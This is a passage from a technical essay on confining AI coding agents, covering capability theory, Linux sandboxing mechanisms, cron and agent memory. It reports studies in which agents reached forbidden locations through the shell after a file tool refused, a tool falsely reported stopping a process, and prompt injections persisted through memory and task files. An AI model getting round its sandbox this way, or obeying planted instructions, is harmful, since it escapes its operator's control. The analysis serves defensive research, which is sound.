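Under the de jure test, W cannot acquire the right to write to D. Only R holds that right, and the graph contains no take or grant arrows through which it could be transferred. W can create any number of new nodes, but none of them will connect it to R.

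For the de facto test, the question is whether W can in effect write to D. Bishop and Snyder point out that their rules also work for writing if one swaps read and write throughout. Two steps are enough:

1. W can write to F and R can read F. By the swapped version of the post rule, W can in effect write to R.
2. W can in effect write to R, and R can write to D. By the swapped version of the spy rule, W can in effect write to D.

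The answer is yes. Adding P would not change either result, because P has no take or grant arrow to R but can write to F.

The result shows that W could influence D, but not how much. The graph would look the same if R only counted the lines in F and published the total, although W could then do far less harm. The rights in Bishop and Snyder's model do not include execution, and they note that programs stored in files are hard to classify. Such a program is passive on disk but can move information once something runs it.

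They also assume that every subject cooperates fully, which they concede may be unrealistic. They suggest counting the subjects a transfer requires, since a large group of conspirators is harder to recruit than a small one. This makes sense for people with secrets, but it would underestimate the risk from R, which doesn't have to be recruited because it runs files from scripts/ by design.

The results also depend on when the graph is drawn. W's right to write to F expires at 10:15, so a graph drawn at 02:00 will leave out the arrow from W to F. Under both tests, W will then appear unable to affect D, even though R is about to run W's file. To catch this, an analyst would have to use a graph from before the right expired or keep a record of earlier writes.

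An experiment by Hegelich and colleagues illustrates why checking one step at a time is insufficient. They simulated 12 five-stage attacks on coding agents and tested an idealized policy that judged every action separately. It missed four attacks because every action in them stayed within the scope of the assigned task. The test was small and the researchers also built a competing defense, but the de facto rules predict this kind of failure.

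### Which of the two attenuation bounds

Miller adapted the distinction between de jure and de facto transfers to separate permission from authority. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a computer's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may talk to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file but not the permission. His authority depends on both who holds which permissions and how Alice behaves. If she stopped taking requests, he would lose it without any change in permissions.

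Nobody can calculate a program's authority exactly in general, because it depends on what other programs will do, so Miller compares several bounds on it. Some use only the topology, meaning the graph of who has permission to access what. Others also use known facts about how certain programs behave. The table below shows whether each of the main bounds, applied to W, includes a deployment.

| Quantity | Basis | If R runs any file in scripts/ | If R runs only files the operator approved |
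|---|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | The rights W holds now | No | No |
| Topology-based bound on permissions | The rights W might ever acquire, judging by the graph | No | No |
| Eventual authority | Everything W can in fact cause | Yes | No |
| Behavior-based bound on authority | The graph and the known behavior of R | Yes | No |
| Topology-based bound on authority | The graph alone | Yes | Yes |

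The two rows on permissions are the same whether or not R checks for approval, so they cannot reveal the danger, which is why Miller calls such analyses unsafe. The last row is safe but too cautious, because it would rule out the arrangement even after the operator had fixed R. Miller favors the behavior-based bound on authority, which rules out every dangerous arrangement and can still allow many harmless ones. It requires knowing how R behaves, and is only as reliable as that knowledge.

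Attenuation limits only permissions, because the check C′ ⊆ C compares just the contents of grants. It does not limit W's authority, which also depends on the permissions and behavior of programs outside the chain.

Limiting W to a subset of P's permissions does not even guarantee that W has no more authority than P. The guarantee happens to hold for this team, but suppose the operator configured R to run only files written by W, because W specializes in release scripts. W, but not P, could then cause a deployment.

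Miller also points out that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority. W's grant may well satisfy least permission, but it gives W far too much authority.

Miller's definitions were informal. A decade later, *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal versions for a small programming language, along with definitions of the various bounds.

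### Capabilities written into memory

The deployment gives W no new permission. A separate objection to capability systems is that permissions themselves can leak through stored data. In 1984, the security researcher W. E. Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce a standard military secrecy rule. Under this rule, a program that handles secrets may read less secret material but may not write to it, because writing could reveal the secrets to programs with lower clearance.

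Boebert's argument involves two programs and an area of memory that is not secret. The low-clearance program has a capability to read and write this memory, while the high-clearance program has one that only permits reading. The low-clearance program stores its own capability in the memory, and the high-clearance program reads it. The high-clearance program can then write there too, so it can pass secrets to the low-clearance program, even though both programs have used only capabilities they legitimately held.

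Miller and colleagues reply that such claims confuse different things that are all called capabilities. One is a key made of ordinary data, which anyone who can read it can also copy and use. In the systems they defend, the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from data. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already have access to both, and she must send the capability over a connection that can carry it. If the high-clearance program receives only data from the memory, it can read every bit without acquiring a capability.

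They also point to KeyKOS as a working system that confined programs, which even one of the critics they quote acknowledged. The reply is convincing for systems built this way, but Boebert is right that permission to read data must not automatically include permission to collect any capabilities stored with the data.

Many credentials for AI agents are more like keys. If P saved its macaroon in a file in the repository, W could copy it and use all of P's permissions. W could do the same with Niyikiza's tokens if P saved its private key there. No attenuation check would detect this, because P never formally delegated the permissions.

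Separating capabilities from data would block this route, but R would still deploy the software, because W's file contains instructions, not credentials, and R needs no credentials from W. In Bishop and Snyder's terms, the separation prevents a de jure transfer but not the de facto one.

### Permission re-delegation on Android

Phones provided evidence that confused deputies were common in everyday software. On Android in 2011, users approved a list of permissions for each app when they installed it, and the system isolated apps from each other. But apps could still accept requests from other apps. If an app with permission to change the phone's settings did so at the request of an app without that permission, the list the user had approved for the second app no longer limited it much.

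Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied this problem in *Permission Re-Delegation*. More than a third of the 872 apps they surveyed had permissions for sensitive resources and also accepted requests from other apps. These apps were at risk, but many may have handled requests safely. For stronger evidence, the researchers looked for working attacks on the apps that came with Android and found 15 vulnerabilities in five of them. Wei and Xiong cite this work as an early demonstration of a failure that now recurs when AI agents delegate.

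The researchers also built a defense. When an app receives a message from an app with fewer permissions, the operating system reduces the receiver's permissions to match. This applies attenuation to requests as well as grants, and it stopped the attacks they had found. But it also prevents an app from deliberately offering a limited service to apps with fewer permissions, unless the system makes an exception.

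Under the same rule, R would lose its permission to deploy as soon as it received a request from W. But W never sends R a message, so the rule would not apply. Instead, R finds a file almost 16 hours after W wrote it, when W may no longer be running.

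## Scripts that an agent writes and then has run

W's grant lets it write only to scripts/, but W also needs a shell to test what it writes. If the limits are built into W's file tool, a script that W starts from the shell can bypass them. The script is bound only if the limits apply to W's processes. Operating systems can enforce such limits well, but they offer much less protection when R starts the same script at 02:00, because R is not one of W's processes.

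### Three coding agents and a file outside the workspace

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the limits in three command-line coding agents: Claude Code (version 2.1.289), Codex CLI (0.160.0) and Gemini CLI (0.62.0). They argue that such an agent does the work of an operating system because it manages files, processes and network connections for several activities at once. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in the agents. They found none for 65 of the mechanisms, most of which were protections. Many of these verdicts rest on reading documentation, so they also ran 13 experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms.

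Each run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In scripted runs, a fixed script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to test whether the host program blocks an action regardless of what a model might choose. In real-model runs, the model decided what to do, and Li and colleagues ran each configuration five times. They judged the results from the files and processes in the container because tool output can be wrong. For example, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the host program had refused.

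The agents have several permission modes, including a bypass mode that turns off approval prompts. In the first experiment, the agent had to write a harmless file outside its workspace, the directory it is supposed to work in. Gemini CLI's file tool refused even in bypass mode and caught attempts to disguise the location, while the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI did not refuse in that mode. A shell command reached the location in all three agents. With a real model, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had refused. No attacker was involved, and the model was just finishing its task.

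A bypass mode is meant to remove limits, which is a fair defense of Claude Code and Codex CLI, since their protections held in the default mode and in an intermediate mode for editing files. In those modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. But Gemini CLI's file tool still refuses access outside the workspace in bypass mode, so a user could reasonably think that the boundary still exists. Li and colleagues consider this kind of check the most dangerous, because the system appears protected.

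The results for network access were similar. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have tools for fetching web pages, and both tools checked the destination before contacting a machine on the internal network. A scripted shell command reached that machine under all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI, which has no fetch tool, reached it in five of five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five. Claude Code's model made no attempt, so this result does not show that Claude Code would have blocked one. All three agents used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their instructions and tools, but Li and colleagues did not separate these factors.

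Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model review actions before they run. Li and colleagues tested both reviewers with five kinds of failure, such as a malformed reply or a dropped connection. Both tools blocked the action in all five cases, but only after one to three minutes of retries. When the reviewers worked normally, Codex CLI's approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The refusal message in the remaining case suggested that the agent might try another tool, which is risky when limits differ between tools. Both reviewers read text that the agent has written, and Codex CLI stores its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can change. Li and colleagues did not try to trick a reviewer into approving something harmful, so they could not measure how well the reviewers resist manipulation.

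### What the agents could change or leave running

The other experiments covered the files an agent relies on later, the processes it starts, and what its sub-agents inherit.

| Test | Result | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes its own settings file | All three could in bypass mode; Gemini CLI also could in its editing mode | 5 of 5 in each configuration |
| Agent saves a note for later | All three loaded it as instructions in the next session | Scripted |
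| Someone adds a forged record to a saved session | All three loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed | 24 of 24; they ignored a wrongly formatted record in 18 of 18 |
| User resumes a session | None restored the earlier permission mode | 3 of 3 |
| Agent stops a background task | Claude Code reported success but the process kept running; Codex CLI stopped it; Gemini CLI had no tool for this | 5 of 5 for each agent |
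| Sub-agent writes outside the workspace | It succeeded exactly when its parent could | 45 of 45 |
| Agent reads a secret held by another process under the same account | Possible under all three | With a real model, 9 of 15 revealed the secret |
| A file changes between the agent's reading and writing it | Only Claude Code's own write tool rejected the outdated change | With a real model, 99 of 99 valid runs kept the other change |
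| A tool returns a false time | All three accepted it | 15 of 15 |

Li and colleagues showed that agents can write to their settings files, but did not show that a later session adopts the changes. Forging a session record requires write access to the user's files, so they do not regard it as an exploit by itself. But an agent with a shell often has that access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session records. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because a filter rejected the form of the command, not because it protects the record.

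In some tests the model's habits made up for a missing check. It usually reread a file before changing it, so it rarely overwrote anyone else's work. A false date in a note did not change the model's actions in any of 30 runs, because it checked the system clock. A different model might not have these habits, and they would not restrain an agent that an attacker had misled.

If the operator tells Claude Code to end W's background task at 10:15 and the stop fails in the same way, the operator sees a success message while the process continues. If the repository is a directory on the same machine, the process can keep writing to it. The experiment with false times suggests that an enforcement point should also read the time from its own clock instead of accepting it from W.

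These results come from one model, running without a person present, and from particular versions of products that change often. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so Li and colleagues say only that they saw no exceptions. The scripted runs are stronger evidence because they do not depend on a model's behavior.

### Limits that every descendant inherits

A script that W runs can be kept within W's limits by attaching them to W's process tree, which is a running program and all the programs it has started, directly or indirectly. The kernel then applies the same checks whether W writes a file with its file tool, a shell command or its own script.

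However, starting a program can increase permissions. On Linux, a program starts another with a request called execve, and some programs run with their owner's permissions instead of those of the person who starts them. A setting called no_new_privs prevents this, but it doesn't remove permissions a process already has. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can turn the setting on, every process it starts inherits the setting, and nobody can turn it off again.

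Seccomp removes abilities from a process by filtering its system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The process's children have to obey the same filters. A process may add more filters, and when they disagree, the most restrictive result applies. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox." One reason is that a filter sees only the direct arguments of a system call. A program passes a file name as the address of some text in memory, and the filter isn't allowed to read that text because the program could change it after the check. Seccomp can therefore stop W from opening any files, but it can't distinguish scripts/ from the rest of the repository.

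Landlock can make this distinction. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process lists the directories it may use and what it may do in each, then gives up all other access of that kind. W's host program could allow W to read throughout the repository, write in scripts/ and use the programs it needs. The kernel would then refuse any other write by W, its shell or its scripts.

If D is what a process may do now, and N is a new set of rules it adopts, its new limits are

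D′ = D ∩ N

The intersection cannot contain anything outside D, so D′ ⊆ D regardless of what N contains. If W started a program with rules that allowed writing to the whole repository, that program would still have at most W's 110 permissions. Like macaroons, Landlock therefore enforces attenuation without comparing grants, but it applies to processes instead of credentials.

Landlock has gaps that an operator would need to know about:

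- It doesn't restrict files that the process opened before adopting the rules.
- It cannot yet control some operations, including changes to a file's owner or its permission settings.
- Older kernels support fewer limits. The recommended practice is to drop unsupported limits and carry on, so the same agent may be less confined on an older machine.
- None of its rules has an expiry time.

Because of the last gap, the host program has to end all of W's processes at 10:15. A process that survives, as one did in the experiment with Claude Code, stays inside W's limits but can still write to scripts/ at 10:16.

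OpenBSD, another Unix-family operating system, has a mechanism called pledge, whose restrictions do not automatically carry over when a process executes a new program. A process uses pledge to limit itself to certain groups of operations, called promises, such as reading files or using the network. The kernel usually kills the process if it attempts anything else, and the process can drop promises later but never add them. OpenBSD's official manual page, *PLEDGE(2)*, explains that a newly executed program starts without a pledge unless its parent set promises for it in advance, and that the new program "hopefully makes a new pledge soon." This is reasonable for trusted programs whose developers know which operations they need. For an agent's scripts, the host program must either set those promises in advance or forbid starting programs.

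| Mechanism | What it limits | What a newly started program inherits |
|---|---|---|
| no_new_privs | Gaining privileges by starting a program | The same limit |
| Seccomp | Types of system call and their direct arguments | The same filters |
| Landlock | Directories, network ports and some other resources | The same rules |
| pledge | Broad groups of operations | Nothing, unless the parent set promises for it |

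### Why interpreters complicate the control of execution

An operator might prefer to stop W from running its own scripts. Linux can refuse to execute a file, but a script can also run through an interpreter, a program that reads instructions from a file and carries them out. The kernel treats the interpreter as the running program and the script as a file it reads. W is allowed to read everything in the repository, so a ban on executing files in scripts/ would not stop an interpreter from running the scripts there.

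A newer kernel feature addresses this by letting an interpreter check, before it follows a script, whether the kernel would allow the file to execute directly. The check doesn't run anything. Linus Torvalds merged the feature on 23 January 2025, for Linux 6.14, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* recommends checking the file that the interpreter has already opened rather than checking by name, because someone could replace the file between the check and the reading.

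Two settings determine what the interpreter should do with the answer. One restricts files, and the other restricts commands that someone types in or passes to the interpreter as text.

| Restrict files | Restrict typed commands | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything; the check only helps administrators see what they would block |
| On | Off | Refuse files that the kernel would not execute, but accept typed commands |
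| Off | On | Run any file, but refuse typed commands |
| On | On | Refuse both |

In *security*, the note that accompanied the settings, Salaün (2024) adds that ordinary processes can turn them on and other processes inherit them, as with seccomp and Landlock. An operator can therefore apply them to an agent's whole process tree.

The scheme works only if the interpreter checks with the kernel before running a script. W could bring its own interpreter that skips the check if it can write a program somewhere and execute it there. The documentation therefore recommends a policy under which no place is both writable and executable. Such a policy would interfere with a coding agent's normal work, which includes writing programs and running them to test them.

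For a service like R, turning on both settings is more practical, and the documentation recommends this combination for system services that may run only trusted scripts. But the operator still has to decide which scripts count as trusted. On Linux, a file's owner can normally mark it as executable, and Landlock can't yet prevent this, so W could mark its own script. The operator would have to forbid execution from scripts/ by some means outside W's control, or use a system that verifies each file's contents. Even then, the kernel can only allow or block a script, and any script it allows runs with all of R's permissions.

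### Limiting generated code through its programming language

A programming language can allow finer checks, because its compiler can examine which resources a piece of code uses. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built in Scala 3. The developer leaves a gap in a program, describes the task in words and specifies the type of result, such as a list of whole numbers. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had typed it there, and the code runs only if all of it passes. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again.

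In one example, the generated code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. In many languages, the subtraction would happen before anyone noticed the error. LACUNA rejects all of the generated code, so the balance remains 100.

LACUNA uses capabilities to limit the code's authority. The code can read a file or use the network only if a capability for it is available at the gap. If the developer provides a capability to read one file and none for the network, the model's code cannot send the file anywhere, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

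The compiler also checks whether code could keep a capability beyond the part of the program where it is allowed. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which file access is available only within one block. The compiler accepts code that reads a file there and returns its text, but rejects code that returns a function for reading files later, because the function would carry the capability out of the block. Within a single program, this prevents something very similar to a script keeping its access after its permission ends.

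It wouldn't stop W's file from causing a deployment, though. If W had a capability to write to scripts/, the compiler would accept code that wrote deployment instructions there.

Zhao and colleagues note that code can get around the check by looking up parts of the program by name while it runs, or by launching a separate program outside the language. Scala's safe mode forbids both. Without safe mode, they advise treating the generated code as ordinary untrusted code. In safe mode, an agent that needs to run a test suite would have to use a function the developer provides, and the compiler would not limit what the tests do once they run as separate programs.

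They also tested LACUNA on AgentDojo, the set of simulated attacks that Muruaga used. Out of 949 attempts with each model, seven attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. The protection depends on how narrowly the developer defines the capabilities, and an attacker can still misuse one that the task needs. The comparison includes two other defenses but no undefended agent, so it is hard to tell how many attacks LACUNA itself stopped.

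The restrictions may also make agents less useful. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". A weaker model had more difficulty with the language, and the compiler rejected 89% of its code on one group of tasks. Most agent software uses Python, which lacks the checks LACUNA needs, and Scala's capability checks are still experimental.

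### When a program outside the process tree runs the file

Build tools, test runners and deployment services run instructions that other people have written. A build tool follows a project's files to turn source code into a finished program, and a test runner executes the project's tests. Whether W's limits apply to these tools depends on who starts them.

Suppose W changes a script and runs the test suite from its shell. The test runner is a descendant of W, so the kernel applies W's limits to the tests and to anything they start. If a build server runs the same tests, they have the build server's permissions. If a developer downloads the change and runs the tests on a laptop, they can use everything in the developer's account. The tests gain these permissions without any change to the file or to W's grant. P could change more of these programs than W can, because P may write to every file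 in the repository, including the tests and the build instructions.

Inherited limits don't reach R, by design. Landlock's rules bind the descendants of the process that adopted them, and the operator starts R separately. According to the Linux kernel documentation, if every process under an account has no_new_privs set, an attacker using that account must first "compromise something without the no_new_privs bit set" to escalate privileges. W can use R, which lacks that bit, without compromising it.

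Landlock's limits extend slightly beyond the process tree. When a confined process opens a file and passes the file descriptor to another program, the original limits stay attached to the descriptor. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that this prevents a confused deputy. But the limits only cover operations on that file, such as whether the program may shorten it. They do not affect what R does after reading instructions in the file, and R opens the file for itself, so it does not receive the limited descriptor anyway.

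Newer versions of Landlock can also stop a process from connecting to local servers that run outside its limits. This helps with tools that keep a background server running, since W could otherwise use the server to do things that W's own processes aren't allowed to do. But this blocks only connections that W tries to make, and W never connects to R.

Before running a file from scripts/, R could start a child process and restrict it with Landlock. If the restrictions matched W's grant, the script couldn't deploy anything. R could let the script prepare a package, then deploy it using R's own code. The script would no longer have access to R's credentials, although it would still determine what was in the package. R would also need to know which limits to apply, but an ordinary file contains no record of the grant W had when writing it.

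### Read-only paths

A simpler precaution is to stop agents from writing to anything R runs. The operator could keep the release scripts in a new directory, release/, which P and W may read but not change. If the kernel enforces this rule on their process trees, neither agent can evade it with a shell command or a script. In the take-grant graph, this removes the arrow from W to the file.

Landlock is easy to misconfigure because its rules can only allow actions, and within one set of rules, a single rule anywhere along a file's path is enough to allow an action. If P may write throughout the repository, adding a rule that allows only reading in release/ changes nothing. The operator must instead list the directories where P may write and leave out release/. Salaün generally recommends attaching rules to the most specific directories possible. Landlock also treats the layers of an overlay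 file system, which many containers use, as separate from the combined view that programs see, so a rule for one does not cover the other.

A correctly protected script may still load a setting, a list of steps or shared code from a directory where W can write. The operator has to find every such file, which Lampson considered the hard part of blocking storage channels. Similarly, P may write the source code of the software that R deploys, so P can influence what that software does in service even if the release script never changes.

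Read-only paths also interfere with some legitimate tasks. If the team wants W to improve the release scripts, a person or another program has to copy W's work into release/. The protection then depends on how carefully that person or program checks the work.

### Separate accounts

The operator can also give each program its own account. By default, the coding agents that Li and colleagues studied have no separate identity and act with the full authority of the person running them. In every one, a process could read secrets held by other processes on the same account, including the keys programs use to identify themselves to outside services. If W and R shared an account, W might be able to take R's deployment key and use it directly. Separate accounts would normally prevent this, and would also let the operator stop W from changing R's settings.

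They do not stop R from running W's file, but they are still worth having because W could reach deployment even more easily without them.

Linux records an owner for each file, so R could refuse to run files that belong to W's account. But a copy usually belongs to the account that made it, regardless of who wrote the contents. If P copies W's script into another directory, or a build server downloads the repository, R can no longer tell from the new files' owner that W wrote any of them.

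## Scheduled jobs, saved settings and memory that outlast a grant

Even if R could tell that W wrote a file, it would run the file at 02:00, long after W's grant ended at 10:15. Schedulers keep requests so that programs can run while the people who requested them are away. Agents now have their own schedulers, as well as settings and memory files that carry instructions from one session to the next.

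### How cron runs a job

The usual scheduler on Unix-family systems is cron. A user lists commands and times in a table called a crontab, and a background program runs each command at the listed time. On Debian, a version of Linux, this program starts when the machine boots, loads all stored crontabs and checks every minute for jobs that are due, according to Debian's *CRON(8)*.

The manual page *crontab(1)* (Vixie and Dean, 2019) describes two lists that control who may install jobs. If an allow list exists, only the users on it may install them. If there is only a deny list, everyone not on it may. If neither exists, only the system administrator may. SUSE's *Restricting cron* explains that SUSE Linux comes without an allow list, so any user not on the deny list can create jobs. An agent running under an ordinary user's account may therefore be able to schedule work without any special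 permission.

The commands in a crontab run under the account of the user who owns it, according to *crontab(5)*. They get that account's permissions, but they do not get the limits of the process that installed them. Landlock and seccomp limits pass from a process to the programs it starts, and cron starts the job:

```
W's host program ───> W's shell ───> W adds an entry to the crontab

cron (running since boot) ───> the job, at its scheduled time
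```

Suppose W runs under a developer's account, and only the limits on its process tree keep it inside scripts/. A job that W installs could then change any file the developer can change. Through that job, W would go from 110 permissions to everything the account allows, without any new grant.

A good sandbox can prevent this escape. Crontabs are stored as files in a system directory, and W's Landlock rules allow writing only in scripts/. The program that installs crontabs would inherit those rules when W started it, so it could not save the new entry. But this works only if the operator has confined W's whole process tree, and it does not affect R's existing schedule.

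### From 10:15 to 02:00

R runs the file 15 hours and 45 minutes after W's grant expires. Suppose the operator discovers at 10:20 that someone has misled W, and tries to undo the damage. The table shows how each action would affect R's nightly run and a job that W had managed to install for itself.

| Operator's action | R's run of W's file | W's own cron job |
|---|---|---|
| Let W's grant expire | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
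| Revoke W's token | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| End all of W's processes | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Bar W's account from installing jobs | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Remove the account's crontab | Goes ahead | Stops |
| Restore the old file in scripts/ | Runs the old version | Goes ahead, unless it needs W's version |

*crontab(1)* includes a warning about the behavior in the fourth row. The allow and deny lists restrict only who can install jobs, so a user's existing jobs keep running until someone removes the crontab.

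Expiring or revoking W's token does not stop the 02:00 job, because neither R nor cron presents that token when the job runs. A recurring job is worse, because one write at 10:05 can have an effect every night for months.

Finding what to remove can also be difficult. A crontab entry contains a time and a command, but not the grant under which an agent added it. If several agents share an account, the operator has to work out which entries came from W.

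### How agents store work for later

Agents have several equivalents of cron. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, in the open-source agent programs Hermes and Nanobot. Hermes checks for due jobs every 60 seconds and starts a new sub-agent for each one. The agent that created the job takes no part in running it, so it has no chance to reconsider. Nanobot has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. The host program then tells the agent to read a task file, which the agent itself can write to, and carry out each task without asking for confirmation.

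Memory works similarly. Nanobot rebuilds the model's instructions from stored files every time the user sends a message. These include a memory file, which Nanobot prefaces with a direction to apply saved preferences as "standing instructions, no confirmation needed." Anything the agent writes to that file becomes part of its instructions from the next message on. The three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested treat saved notes in much the same way.

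Settings files can have more direct effects. Some host programs support start-up hooks, which are commands the program runs automatically when a session begins. The model never requests these commands, so a check on its tool calls would miss them.

| What an agent leaves behind | Its runner | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in an agent's scheduler | A new sub-agent | At the scheduled time |
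| Line in a task file | The same agent, woken by a timer | At every wake-up |
| Start-up hook | The host program | When a session begins |
| Saved approval | The host program's permission check | When a later command matches |
| Note in memory | The model | In every later session that loads it |

In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) study agents that run continuously under their owner's identity, with messaging, memory, scheduling and a shell all in one process. They use the term "sleeper channel" for untrusted input that enters by one route, is stored, and later takes effect by another. They trace one through the source code of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, where a scheduled job becomes a confused deputy. Because the job runs under the owner's identity, it has the owner's authority regardless of where its instructions came from.

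In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works and found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, undoing its effects or giving it up. They point out that developers usually judge an agent's safety one session at a time, so an agent seems safe if its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorized. This approach can miss harmful instructions that were stored weeks earlier.

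### Measuring attacks that continue in later sessions

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published CarryoverBench, which tests whether a single prompt injection can keep working after the attacker has gone. It has 101 attacks across 12 everyday scenarios, such as banking, email and code review. In 35 of the attacks, the harm occurs in the same session. Another 30 try to get the agent to add a task to its heartbeat file, and 36 try to get it to save a harmful note in memory.

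The attacker can place text only in something the agent reads, such as an email, and cannot access the agent's files. An attack through stored state succeeds only if the agent saves the instruction, which Xu and colleagues call planting, and then acts on it in a later session. They ran five later sessions for each attack, each with a fresh agent and no chat history. They used fixed rules to determine whether an attack had succeeded, because a model acting as judge could itself be manipulated by the injected text.

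They tested five models in Nanobot. The table gives percentages of all the attacks in each group.

| Model | Task file: planted | Task file: acted on in fifth session | Memory: planted | Memory: acted on in fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 36.1 |
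| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 41.7 |

The models differed greatly in how often they saved the instruction, but once it was in the task file, they nearly always obeyed it. Success rates hardly changed between the first and fifth sessions. The largest drops in the task-file group, for Gemini and Qwen, were two attacks out of 30. This stability is unsurprising, since the stored file stays the same and each new session starts from almost identical input.

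GLM-5 was a partial exception. It acted on fewer than half of the notes planted in its memory, but it never examined the memory file or called a note suspicious. It asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an unfamiliar address, and didn't send it without an answer. This habit also made it less useful on legitimate tasks.

Some of these figures rest on very few cases. GPT-5.4, for example, planted only one of the 30 task-file attacks, so its near-perfect rate of obeying planted tasks means little. The memory results are upper bounds, because every later session used a request related to the planted note, and most real requests would be unrelated. The task-file results don't depend on the user's requests, because the timer fires whatever the user does. At the default interval, a task planted at 10:05 would run about 30 times before R starts at 02:00.

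Xu and colleagues also tried three defenses on Claude, GLM-5 and Qwen. The first added general advice to treat stored text with caution. Claude then planted none of the attacks, but its score on legitimate tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. GLM-5 planted only two of 66 attacks, while Qwen planted more than before. The second defense told agents that they could inspect and edit their stored files, but no agent corrected or deleted a planted entry in any later session. The third marked stored text as untrusted before showing it to the model. This cut the share of successful attacks from 66.7% to 48.5% with Qwen and from 16.7% to 3.0% with Claude, without making either model less useful.

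Nearly all of this improvement came from fewer instructions being planted. None of the defenses reliably stopped a model from obeying an instruction already in storage. All three reach the model as text, so the model may still follow the planted instruction instead. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reliable defense probably has to be built into the host program, outside the text that the model reads.

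The choice of host program makes some difference. When Xu and colleagues repeated the memory attacks in Hermes with four of the models, success rates ranged from 2.8% to 27.8%, compared with 8.3% to 52.8% in Nanobot. Hermes's scanner for suspicious memories flagged none of the 89 attack files. The researchers attribute the lower success rates in Hermes to the models, which recognized the attacks more often when they had Hermes's larger set of tools.

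### Approvals that outlast the task

Stored state can cause harm even when every entry is legitimate. Coding agents often save a user's approvals to avoid repeating the same question. In *When Consent Outlives Context* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how eight agents do this. They traced each approval through the source code, then checked their reading against the agents' actual decisions.

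Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode store rules that allow later actions without asking the user again, but these rules record only part of what the user agreed to. If a Gemini CLI user permanently approves a command that changes the access settings of one file, the stored rule allows the same program to run on any file. Codex stores the beginning of the command but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval, and the rule also applies in other projects.

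Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly approvals accumulate by running up to 64 harmless tasks and then trying actions that normally need approval.

| Agent | What a stored rule matches | Actions allowed without asking after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The program's name | 84% |
| Codex | The beginning of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% |

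Goose reached 100% after a single task.

They then measured how much the stored approvals helped an attacker, using 508 cases from AgentDojo and six models. With no earlier approvals, every attack failed. After 64 harmless tasks, with rules as broad as Goose's, attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.9% with GPT-4.1. They almost never succeeded with Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful action. Attacks succeeded more often because the permission check stopped blocking harmful actions as approvals accumulated. The models generally did not attempt more of them.

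This experiment probably overstates the value of asking again. It blocked every action that would have triggered an approval request, as if the user always refused. Real users sometimes approve harmful actions, particularly if they are used to approving harmless ones.

Narrower rules made attacks much less likely to succeed. When a rule covered only the exact resource the user had approved, attacks succeeded in 1.2% to 3.9% of cases with the four most vulnerable models. Some still succeeded because a later attack could use the same resource for a different purpose.

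Tests on working versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose found the same weakness. Across 55 cases, stored approvals raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points. In two of these cases, the attacker changed a script's contents but not its name or the approved command. The success rate in those two cases rose by 30 points with Codex, 60 with Gemini CLI and 90 with Goose. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they closely resemble W's situation. A user may approve running a file from scripts/, and the approval will still apply after W rewrites the file.

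### Authorizing a job again when it runs

One remedy is to attach the creating agent's grant to the job, so that the scheduler can check the grant before each run. Cron has a limited version of this on systems with SELinux, a Linux extension that enforces a central security policy. By default, a job runs in its creator's default security context, the label that determines what SELinux allows. According to the copy of the cron manual at crontab guru, this may be inadequate if the same user works at several security levels. *crontab(1)* describes an option that records the user's current context in the table, so that cron can apply it later. If the operator had set up a restricted context for W, this option could keep W's job within that context. However, a context has no expiry time, so the job would still run after 10:15.

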